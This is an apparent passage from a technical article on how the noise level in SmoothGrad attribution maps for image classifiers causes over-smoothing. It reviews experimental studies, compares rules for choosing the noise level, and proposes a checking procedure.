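**Agreement between halves.** A low correlation between the two half-maps means that the visible detail is mostly sampling noise. Each map's mean has to be subtracted first. In the earlier image of 5,000 pixel pairs, with σ = 10 and 50 samples, the half-maps have a misleadingly high cosine similarity of 0.96, but their correlation after subtracting the means is 0.07.

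With 5,000 samples, the correlation rises to 0.89. The map is now precise but as over-smoothed as before. The cosine similarity between the exact maps of two unrelated images of this kind is 0.5 without noise and 0.997 at σ = 10.

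## What do experiments that vary the noise level find?

More noise makes SmoothGrad maps more alike between neighbouring inputs and between separately trained networks. It also moves the maps further from the raw gradient. Infidelity, which tests a map against changes in the network's output, improves with moderate noise but worsens with heavy noise. The evidence comes from a handful of studies of image classifiers, none of which set out to test whether unrelated images end up with the same map.

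| Study | Data | Noise | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | MNIST | About 6–115% | Max-sensitivity and infidelity |
| *SAM* | ImageNet | σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | Similarity between maps |
| Ye and Farnia | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Up to 30% on ImageNet | Distance and similarity between maps |
| *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | One σ per dataset | Accuracy of models rebuilt from maps |

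### The best radius on MNIST

In 2019, Yeh and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST to over 99% accuracy and smoothed its gradients with radii from 0.1 to 2.0. For a radius r, they added uniform random noise between −r and r to each pixel. This noise has a standard deviation of r/√3, so σ ranged from 0.06 to 1.15. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest σ is greater than the difference between a black and a white pixel.

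As the radius grew, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose, so the least sensitive map did not predict the output best. Neither score depends on a map's overall size, so the rise in infidelity means that the ratios between attributions became less accurate.

Over-smoothing is a more likely cause of the rise than sampling noise, unless the researchers used the same random noise for neighbouring images. Sampling noise also distorts these ratios and could have caused some of the rise, but independent sampling errors would have pushed max-sensitivity up as well, and it kept falling.

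The best radius also depends on the size of the perturbations in the infidelity test. Here they were large, since each one replaced the whole digit with random noise around a black image. Large perturbations favor smoothing over the raw gradient.

Yeh and colleagues also compared raw and smoothed gradients at a fixed radius of 0.2, equivalent to σ ≈ 0.12, with 200 samples per map. The scores below are averages over 50 images. For the last three rows, they multiplied the maps by the input and measured infidelity by removing square patches, so infidelity is comparable only within a row.

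| Maps | Max-sensitivity, raw | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, raw | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, times input | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

For maps of length 1, a distance of 0.86 means a cosine similarity of 0.63, and a distance of 0.23 means a similarity of 0.97. On MNIST, smoothing therefore made the maps of neighbouring images nearly identical. It also closed about 63% of the infidelity gap between the raw gradient and the best possible map, which had an infidelity of 0.51.

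The improvement was much smaller on colour photographs. On ImageNet, infidelity fell by about 4%. On CIFAR-10, max-sensitivity didn't change, although the paper concludes that smoothing improved both scores on every dataset. A distance of 1.15 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.34. Either the exact maps still changed a lot between neighbours at this radius, or 200 samples left too much sampling noise.

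#### Whether people could use the maps

Lower infidelity did not make the maps noticeably more useful to people. For a small human study, Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network that relied on the picture and a second that learned to rely on the caption because they replaced its pictures with random ones 60% of the time. Sixteen people looked at attribution maps and judged which half each network was using.

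They were right 47% of the time with raw gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, which is what guessing would give. Infidelity, meanwhile, fell from 0.55 to 0.38. Each method received only 32 answers, so the two scores differ by one answer.

Maps optimised for infidelity did much better, at 88%. But the perturbations used to optimise them removed the left or right half of the image, so the maps directly compared the two options people had to choose between. The study used SmoothGrad at a single setting, so it can't show whether a different noise level would have helped.

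### Agreement between separately trained networks

In later experiments, Ye and Farnia used larger networks and tested whether smoothing makes different networks agree. They trained pairs of ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 and pairs of ResNet50 networks on ImageNet, giving each network in a pair a separate set of training images. For each test image, they measured the distance between the pair's maps and the distance from each smoothed map to the same network's raw gradient. As σ grew, the pair's maps consistently moved closer to each other and farther from their own networks' raw gradients.

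Both results could come from shrinkage alone. Suppose that smoothing did nothing except multiply the raw gradients g₁ and g₂ of two networks by a factor c, which falls from 1 towards 0 as σ grows. The two distances would then be

‖cg₁ − cg₂‖ = c‖g₁ − g₂‖ and ‖cg₁ − g₁‖ = (1 − c)‖g₁‖.

The first falls to zero and the second rises, even though the networks' maps are no more similar than before in which pixels they mark as important. Ruling this out would require rescaling the maps to equal length before comparing them. Ye and Farnia's formulas don't include this step, and the normalisation they describe applies to the input images.

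Shrinkage is likely in practice because erratic gradients partly cancel when averaged. If 100 noisy gradients were unrelated, their average would be about a tenth as long as a single one. The distance between two networks' maps would also fall to about a tenth, even though the maps would not really agree.

Another ImageNet experiment has the same problem. Ye and Farnia trained ten networks on ten separate sets of images. As they raised the noise level from 0 to 30%, the maps moved further from the raw gradients, and their variance across the ten networks fell. Scaling every map by c multiplies this variance by c², so the fall could come from smaller map values and does not by itself show agreement.

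#### Measures that shrinkage doesn't affect

Ye and Farnia also used two measures better suited to the question. One is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness in two heatmaps and equals 1 for identical images. The other takes the 500 highest-ranked pixels in each map and divides the number in both sets by the number in either. Scaling down a map's values does not change the ranking of its pixels, so it does not affect this overlap.

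The table gives results for 512 ImageNet test images at 15% noise, with 100 samples per map. Swin-T is a small vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a small convolutional network that is newer than ResNet.

| Pair of networks | SSIM, raw | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, different training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
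| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

The overlap rose for every pair, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, but agreement remained low. An overlap of 0.061 means the two maps share about 57 of their top 500 pixels, and 0.122 means about 109. Two random rankings of a 224 × 224 image would share about five. Even after smoothing, almost four in five of the top pixels differed between two ResNet50s that were alike except for their training photographs.

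SSIM didn't always improve. It stayed the same for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, and with integrated gradients on the same pair it fell from 0.268 to 0.242, even though the overlap rose there too. A conclusion about one pair of networks may therefore depend on the similarity measure.

Ye and Farnia also varied σ for these two measures and report that the effect is strongest when σ is chosen suitably. The plain distance, by contrast, kept falling as they added noise. A best σ fits the theory, since two ReLU networks generally have different limit maps and needn't agree when the noise is very heavy. But with only 100 samples, sampling noise could also make the maps less similar at large σ. If the best σ stayed the same when the sweep was repeated with many more samples, sampling noise would be an unlikely explanation.

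Attribution maps can also be similar because of the input image. When Ye and Farnia multiplied the raw gradients by the input, the SSIM between maps from ResNet50s trained on different images rose from 0.163 to 0.264. This increase was larger than the one SmoothGrad produced, and it probably occurred because both products contain the same image.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

An earlier study, *SAM*, treated increased similarity between networks as a warning sign. Its experiments used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and two ordinary classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, along with versions of both trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes chosen to fool a network. The ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76% of the validation images correctly and the adversarially trained one 56%, so the two had learned different functions.

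The researchers compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with raw gradients of the adversarially trained one. As they raised the number of samples from 0 to 800, the similarity increased by a factor of up to about 1.4. They argue that smoothing could therefore mislead a user into thinking two different classifiers work the same way.

Ye and Farnia interpret the same kind of increase as a gain in stability. Either reading could be right. Smoothing may reveal that both networks rely on the same object, which erratic gradients had hidden, or it may hide a real difference in what they rely on. A similarity score can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure what either network uses.

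Yeh and colleagues compared maps from a trained ResNet-50 with maps from a copy whose final layer they had randomised. With signed attributions, smoothing lowered the rank correlation between the two from 0.17 to 0.10. With absolute values, which users often display for photographs, smoothing raised it from 0.57 to 0.62, so it made these maps no better at revealing that the final layer was random. The increase is small, though, and the networks still shared all their earlier layers.

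#### How much the noise changes the gradient

*SAM* also compares each image's raw gradients before and after adding Gaussian noise of scale 0.1, which helps explain why σ matters more for ordinary networks. The average rank correlation between the two was about 36 times higher for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the ordinary networks was at most about 0.03.

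The pixel ranking from a single noisy copy with σ = 0.1 is therefore almost independent of the raw gradient's ranking. For these networks, SmoothGrad mostly replaces the raw gradient with whatever small part many noisy gradients have in common, rather than just cleaning it up.

This also explains why ordinary networks need so many samples. As a rough model, suppose noisy gradients share 3% of their variance and are otherwise independent. After averaging 50 of them, the independent part has a variance of 0.97/50 ≈ 0.019, compared with 0.03 for the shared part, so about 40% of the map's variance is sampling noise. With 800 samples, that share falls to about 4%. In *SAM*, at σ = 0.15, the pixel-by-pixel difference between maps made with 50 and 800 samples was over five times larger for the ordinary ResNet-50 than for the adversarially trained one.

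The study compared maps at σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and found the same contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Some of the differences between maps may be sampling noise if each map used about 50 samples. The comparison measured only how much the maps differ from one another, so it doesn't show which σ gives the best map or whether 0.3 is too high.

Smoothing helps less when a network's gradients are already stable. Yeh and colleagues multiplied the gradient maps by the input and found that SmoothGrad lowered infidelity from 2.42 to 1.88 for an ordinary MNIST network, but only from 0.36 to 0.35 for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training reduced infidelity far more than SmoothGrad did, although it also changed the model being explained.

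Averages over a dataset can hide over-smoothing in individual maps. *SAM* reports that average accuracy scores for explanations don't reflect how much individual maps change with a method's settings. Its accuracy tests for SmoothGrad varied the number of samples rather than σ, but in a sweep of σ the average score could also look stable while some maps improve and others get worse.

### Rebuilding a model from smoothed maps

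The main evidence that smoothed maps keep their information comes from 2018 experiments in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. The researchers trained a new classifier to match both the outputs and the gradients of an existing one, then measured the new classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test images. They did this for three networks on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10.

Rebuilding the convolutional network took about a hundredth as many queries when they returned gradients as well as outputs. On MNIST, it reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries instead of 1,000. On CIFAR-10, rebuilding the same kind of network took about 100 queries instead of 10,000. Replacing the raw gradients with SmoothGrad maps made practically no difference, even though each map averaged only 10 samples.

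The strength of this evidence against over-smoothing depends on σ. On CIFAR-10, the researchers set σ to one standard deviation of the dataset, or about 25% of the pixel range, which is somewhat above the usual 10–20%. They found no σ that gave a sharp map for the two deeper networks they examined, so the maps were still useful for rebuilding a network even when they didn't look informative to a person.

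The MNIST setting is harder to interpret. The paper gives σ as 1,000 times the dataset's standard deviation, which is about 310 times the pixel range. In units of the pixel range, no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart, so by the bound 0.80·L·D/σ, their exact maps can differ by at most about 7% of L, the length of the longest gradient. With 10 samples, the sampling error could be several times larger.

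That makes the successful rebuilding surprising. The researchers chose this σ because it produced the best-looking maps. They compare it with a best value of about 70% of the data's spread, which they attribute to Smilkov and colleagues. The figure of 1,000 may therefore reflect a difference in units. This result is weak evidence that maps remain informative at such extreme noise, and the CIFAR-10 result is more reliable.

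#### Why many maps reveal more than one

The reconstruction result is compatible with over-smoothing because the researchers had maps for many inputs, whereas a user normally reads one map at a time. With exact maps at every input, Gaussian smoothing can in principle be undone. Smoothing multiplies each wave of frequency ω in the gradient by e^(−σ²ω²/2), which is never zero, so dividing by this factor recovers the original wave. Two ReLU networks with different gradients therefore can't have the same exact SmoothGrad map at every input, however large σ is.

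Undoing the smoothing is only practical for slow variation. At σ = 0.15, a wave that repeats once over the pixel range keeps 64% of its size, so it is easy to restore by dividing by 0.64. Restoring a wave that repeats ten times over that range would multiply any sampling error by about 2 × 10¹⁹.

The reconstruction experiments tested whether the new classifier gave the right labels, and it could do that without reproducing this fine detail from the original gradients. The output queries and the similar network architecture also helped. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't show that smoothing preserved everything in the raw gradient.

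A model with one pixel shows what a single map leaves undetermined. Let f(x) = a·max(0, x − c), where the slope a and the threshold c are unknown. Its SmoothGrad attribution is aΦ((x − c)/σ). Suppose that σ = 0.15 and the attribution at x = 0.4 is 0.5. Two very different models fit this value:

| Model | Raw gradient at 0.4 | SmoothGrad at 0.4 | SmoothGrad at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, c far below 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
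| a = 2, c ≈ 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.49 |

A small change in the pixel affects the output of the first model but not the second. The map at 0.4 is the same for both models, but an exact map at 0.6 differs between them, and the two maps together determine both a and c. A real network has far more unknowns, so determining them would take many more maps. A single heatmap doesn't show which parts come from the network's behaviour at that image and which from its behaviour at the noisy copies.

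## How can the noise level be chosen to avoid over-smoothing?

The simplest rule sets σ to a fixed percentage of the input range. Other rules base σ on the pixel values or the network's output, or use several noise levels at once, and some methods smooth something other than the input. With any of these, the user still has to decide what size of change the map should describe.

### Fixed percentages

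A fixed percentage takes no extra work to apply, but sources differ on which percentage to use. The Xplique library recommends 20%, and MONAI defaults to 15%. Researchers who use SmoothGrad as a baseline for their own methods also choose different values. Mehrpanah and colleagues use 10%, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) uses 15%, and *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses 20%.

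A default noise level can be much better than no smoothing. Murphy and Shrestha tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by restoring and removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how the class score changed. SmoothGrad at 15% noise scored 0.17, compared with 0.02 for the raw gradient. They tried only one noise level for SmoothGrad, so 5% might have scored higher.

One noise percentage can't suit every image, because images differ in how close they are to a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For a flat boundary at distance D, the earlier formula Φ(−D/σ) gives the fraction of noisy copies that cross it. With σ = 0.15, about 2% of the copies cross when D is 0.3, and 37% cross when D is 0.05.

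Input size matters because noise cancels out when a network averages over pixels. Suppose a network relies on the average brightness of a patch covering 1% of the image. With 15% noise, that average varies by about 0.047 in a 32 × 32 image but only 0.007 in a 224 × 224 image, where the patch has 49 times as many pixels.

In a table, a single outlier can greatly inflate the range. If most incomes lie between 20,000 and 80,000 but one is a million, setting σ to 15% of the range makes it roughly 150,000, much larger than the spread of typical incomes. For tables, Murphy and Shrestha use 15% of each column's standard deviation instead.

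In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found that 10–20% noise was enough to push inputs across the decision boundary and lower accuracy significantly. Yet 20% gave the best SmoothGrad maps in most of their experiments. They suggest that SmoothGrad works partly because it collects gradients from the boundary, where the class probability changes fastest. This hypothesis is less convincing for logits, which can be just as steep far from a boundary. If it is right, the default levels help show what separates one class from another, but they are too high for a user who wants to know the effect of small changes.

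### Keeping the noise within the pixel range

Zhou and colleagues propose AdaptGrad, which sets a separate noise level σ for each feature. They consider pixel values below black or above white meaningless, and define a map's "inherent noise" as the probability of sampling them. Taking more samples doesn't reduce this probability.

In 1,000 ImageNet images at 20% noise, 12.6% of the sampled pixel values fell outside the range, and every image had some. Zhou and colleagues don't measure how much of the noise in the map these values cause, and it may not be 12.6%. Out-of-range values can be harmless, as they are for a linear model. A noisy copy whose values all stay in range can still look unlike any photograph in the training data.

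The rule divides the distance from each feature to its nearest bound by a number that depends on a confidence level c:

σ_i = min(x_i − x_min, x_max − x_i) / (√2 · erf⁻¹((1 + c)/2)),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. At the recommended c = 0.95, the divisor is 2.24. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a mid-grey pixel gets σ = 0.22, a pixel at 0.1 or 0.9 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets no noise at all. At most 2.5% of the sampled values then leave the range, half of what a 95% confidence level would allow.

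AdaptGrad needs no more computation than SmoothGrad, and it limits every σ to at most 22% of the range, which rules out extreme settings. But the rule doesn't take the model into account, so 22% may still be far too much for a given network.

Scaling the noise to each pixel's value can make the photograph's brightness show up in the attribution map. Suppose two pixels affect the output through identical waves that repeat once over the pixel range of 0 to 1. Averaging leaves 37% of the wave's slope at a mid-grey pixel and 96% at a pixel with value 0.1. The darker pixel can therefore get a larger attribution even though the network treats both pixels the same way.

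Zhou and colleagues report that AdaptGrad produces sparser maps than SmoothGrad or the raw gradient, with fewer pixels holding most of the attribution. On VGG16, the sparseness score was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.542 for the raw gradient and 0.533 for SmoothGrad, and the order was the same on InceptionV3 and ResNet50. A higher score is some evidence against attributions becoming equal across features, but it doesn't show that the highlighted pixels matter to the network. The study includes no test that removes pixels or predicts changes in the output.

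The comparison also changes both how noise varies across pixels and how much is added overall. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, AdaptGrad's σ would have a root mean square of about 0.13, while SmoothGrad used 0.20. Lower noise alone might explain the sparser maps, and a comparison with SmoothGrad at 13% noise would help settle this.

On MNIST, AdaptGrad scored almost the same as the raw gradient on two further checks, which tested whether the maps fit what the model had learned and whether they stayed the same when a constant was added to the data. This is expected, because the rule adds no noise to black pixels and the digits have mostly black backgrounds.

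Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a symmetric Gaussian limits them to the shorter distance, so AdaptGrad may leave more of the raw gradient's noise in the map. They also acknowledge that c is still chosen empirically.

### Keeping the class score high

Murphy and Shrestha base σ on the network's output. Their method, Reveal-IG, adds up attributions along a path of noise distributions. The path starts with broad noise that carries no information about the image and ends with narrower noise centred on it. In one version, a binary search between 1/256 and 1 finds, for each image, the largest final σ that satisfies

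f_σ(x) ≥ 0.95 · f(x),

where f is the logit of the class. The search estimates the average f_σ(x) from 10 noisy copies. These values of σ apply to normalised pixels, whose range is about 4.8, so σ = 1 is a noise level of about 21%.

Murphy and Shrestha use the rule to set the end of Reveal-IG's path, but the same search could provide an upper limit for SmoothGrad's σ. Eight halvings would locate this limit to within 1/256, using 80 forward passes and no gradients.

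If noise destroyed the patterns that identify the class, the average score would usually fall, and the search would reject that σ. The rule also keeps SmoothGrad's linear fit from falling more than 5% below the network's output at x.

However, the rule checks only the value of the output, while attributions depend on its slope. For max(x₁, x₂), noise can only raise the average output, so every σ passes. At (1, 0), the search would choose its maximum of σ = 1, where the attributions are 0.76 and 0.24 instead of 1 and 0.

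A saturated classifier can pass the rule even when its map is nearly flat. Suppose the rule uses a probability that stays between 0.99 and 1 at all the noisy copies. The average is well above the threshold, but the earlier bound R/(2σ) limits the map's length to 0.005 at σ = 1.

Using logits avoids this kind of saturation but doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same. If "dog" has a logit of 20 and "wolf" has 19.5, the average for "dog" can fall to 19 and still pass, even if "wolf" now scores higher. Applying the rule to the difference between the two logits would be safer. With only ten samples, the standard error of the average is also 32% of the standard deviation across copies, so repeating the search can give a different σ.

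Murphy and Shrestha compared this rule with six fixed values on a ResNet-50. The table gives two of their four measures, and higher is better for both. The first is based on restoring and removing the pixels with the most positive attribution. The second is the correlation between the summed attribution of random groups of pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are removed.

| Final σ | Share of pixel range | Restoring and removing pixels | Correlation with output changes |
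|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 0.1% | 0.124 | 0.035 |
| 0.0625 | 1.3% | 0.194 | 0.070 |
| 0.125 | 2.6% | 0.217 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.234 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.227 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.177 | 0.054 |
| 95% rule | Varies by image | 0.219 | 0.067 |

Both measures improve up to σ = 0.25 and then get worse. That fixed value did better than the 95% rule on three of the four measures. On the fourth, the share of positive attribution that falls on the labelled object, the rule did slightly better (0.61 against 0.60). The comparison somewhat favours the fixed value, because it was the best of six settings on the same images. The best σ may also be different for SmoothGrad, because Reveal-IG's maps include gradients from the broader noise earlier in the path.

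### Using several scales

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies for maps that change with σ, both of which average squared gradients. For the first, a standard scale, they treat the gradient and the noise together as a filter and choose the σ at which this filter best matches the strengths of the waves in the classifier. To find this σ, a user computes the average squared gradient at several noise levels, sums its entries at each level, multiplies each sum by σ^(5/2) and picks the σ with the largest result.

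This criterion can lead to over-smoothing. For max(x₁, x₂), the squared derivatives add up to 1 at every noise level, so the criterion's value keeps growing with σ and never reaches a maximum. The same happens for sin(x), whose average squared gradient approaches ½. The criterion's derivation also relies on the power-spectrum formula for squared gradients, which failed for the two sine waves, so a maximum doesn't have its theoretical meaning.

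In their experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues limited σ and also faded the image out as they added noise. To find the limit, they increased the noise and tracked the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how uncertain the classifier is. The entropy rose at first, then fell on ImageNet and levelled off on Food101, a set of food photographs, although they had expected it to keep rising towards its maximum. They set the limit just before the entropy stopped rising, because the maps looked worse beyond that point.

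The entropy check needs only forward passes, so it takes little compute, but the limit it gives is loose. The classifier may become uncertain at noise levels well below that limit, and over-smoothing can start well before that. The fall on ImageNet also casts doubt on rules based on the class score. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute it partly to large inputs producing large logits, which make the classifier overconfident. A high score under heavy noise may therefore be weak evidence that the network still recognises the object.

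The evidence for the standard scale is mixed. The researchers tested it on 10,000 ImageNet images by inserting and deleting the highest-ranked pixels. For a vision transformer, ordinary SmoothGrad at 10% noise had an insertion score of 0.230 (higher is better). Squaring the gradients raised the score to 0.375, and adding the standard scale raised it to 0.412, so most of the gain came from squaring. For a ResNet-50, the standard scale made the deletion score worse, raising it from 0.157 to 0.187.

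The second remedy, SpectralLens, averages the squared gradients over noise scales drawn uniformly between zero and the limit. It used 256 noisy copies per image on average, about five times the usual 50. On the vision transformer, SpectralLens had the best deletion score, 0.149, compared with 0.170 for the standard scale.

Averaging over scales makes the map less dependent on any one σ, but the user still has to choose the upper limit. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0) with ordinary additive noise, averaging over σ from 0 to 1 gives attributions of 0.91 and 0.09, while averaging from 0 to 10 gives 0.60 and 0.40. The average can also hide reversals in feature ranking. Showing separate maps at three or four noise levels takes about as much computation and lets the reader see these reversals.

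### Smoothing something else

#### The network's weights

NoiseGrad perturbs the network's weights instead of the input. Bykov and colleagues multiply every weight by a random number with mean 1, compute the attribution map, and average the maps from several perturbed networks. They choose the weight noise so that the gap between accuracy and chance shrinks by about 5%. For a ten-class network with 95% accuracy, where chance is 10%, accuracy would fall to about 91%.

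The rule adapts to each model but not to each image, and it requires labelled test data. Bykov and colleagues found 10 samples sufficient, though each sample takes more computation than in SmoothGrad because a network usually has more weights than an input has features.

One test of NoiseGrad used MNIST digits pasted onto CIFAR photographs, where only the digit determines the label. The share of top-ranked pixels that fell on the digit was 0.73 for the raw gradient, 0.83 for SmoothGrad at 20% noise and 0.83 for NoiseGrad. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map can change between neighbouring inputs, was 0.059 for SmoothGrad and 0.022 for NoiseGrad. NoiseGrad's maps were therefore much more stable but hardly better at locating the digit. Combining both kinds of noise raised the share to 0.84.

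Weight noise can also cause over-smoothing. In their examples, maps improved up to a weight noise of about 0.4. Above that level, the perturbed networks could no longer classify the images and the maps became noisy. Even at moderate levels, the map is an average over similar networks, so it could hide a defect specific to the network a user wants to debug.

#### The finished heatmap

Blurring the finished map doesn't use distant inputs, so it can't cause the kind of over-smoothing discussed here. But the user has to choose the width of the blur, and in a signed map, blurring can erase an edge if the attributions on its two sides have opposite signs.

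*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* includes a test that exposes leakage from blurring. The test arranges four images in a grid and disconnects each image from the class scores of the others, so any attribution outside the relevant image must be wrong. SmoothGrad's signed average is exactly zero there at every σ, because the score's derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero at every noisy copy. A blur, by contrast, moves some attribution across the border between images.

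A user who mainly wants a readable picture may get a better result by running SmoothGrad with a small σ and then lightly blurring the output than by using a large σ.

#### Part of a transformer's gradient

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) removes some of the erratic variation before averaging. It writes each layer of a vision transformer as an input-dependent matrix multiplied by the input. By the product rule, the layer's derivative is the sum of the matrix itself and a term that comes from the matrix changing with the input. DAVE keeps only the matrix.

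A one-pixel example shows why this can help. Let f(x) = g(x)·x, where g(x) is 1 plus a ripple of amplitude 0.01 that repeats every 0.01. Near x = 0.5, the full derivative swings between about −2.1 and 4.1, while g stays between 0.99 and 1.01. For a ReLU unit, g is a switch with value 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and discarding it changes nothing. Any difference comes from attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions.

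DAVE then averages the result over slightly rotated or shifted copies of the image and over copies with Gaussian noise. It undoes each rotation or shift in the resulting map before averaging. Finally, it multiplies the average by the input. Wróbel and colleagues report that the final maps are more stable and spatially precise than those from existing methods.

DAVE still requires choosing a noise scale, and the part it discards can contain real effects. Suppose one pixel matters only because it determines the network's attention to another, so that f = g(x₁)·x₂. DAVE's matrix for this function gives x₁ no weight, although changing x₁ changes the output.

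### A procedure for choosing σ

None of the rules above is reliable enough to use without checking the result. The steps below combine the rules' useful parts with the checks for over-smoothing and work for any model with gradients.

1. Before looking at any map, choose s, the typical size of the changes in each feature that the explanation should cover.
2. Compute unscaled maps at several noise levels, such as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The same forward passes also give the average class score and the share of copies that keep the predicted class.
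3. Plot the infidelity of each map for perturbations of size s, next to the infidelity of a blank map. Reject any σ whose map does no better than the blank one.
4. Check the correlation between the two half-maps at each σ. If it is low, increase n or reduce σ.
5. Among the remaining maps, prefer the smallest σ whose infidelity is close to the lowest.
6. Report σ in the units of the input, n, the length of the map before rescaling, and whether the average used signed, absolute or squared gradients.

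With Gaussian perturbations, the exact infidelity is lowest at σ = s, so users can't choose s from the plot. They can see from it how much a smaller σ would raise infidelity. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) with s = 1, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 raises infidelity only from 21% to 27% of the blank map's and keeps x₁'s attribution at 0.92 instead of 0.76.

Debugging one prediction is best done with a small s and a small σ, and the model should still assign the predicted class to nearly all the noisy copies. For a misclassified photograph close to a decision boundary, this may allow only a little noise. Some speckle will probably remain, but lightly blurring the map can make it easier to read.

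A larger σ is easier to justify when the aim is to learn what a model relies on in general. Even then, maps of many real inputs at a moderate σ are better evidence than one map at a large σ, because very noisy copies don't resemble the inputs the model receives in use. If the maps of unrelated inputs differ at 5% noise but are nearly identical at 20%, the extra noise has removed input differences that the model responds to.
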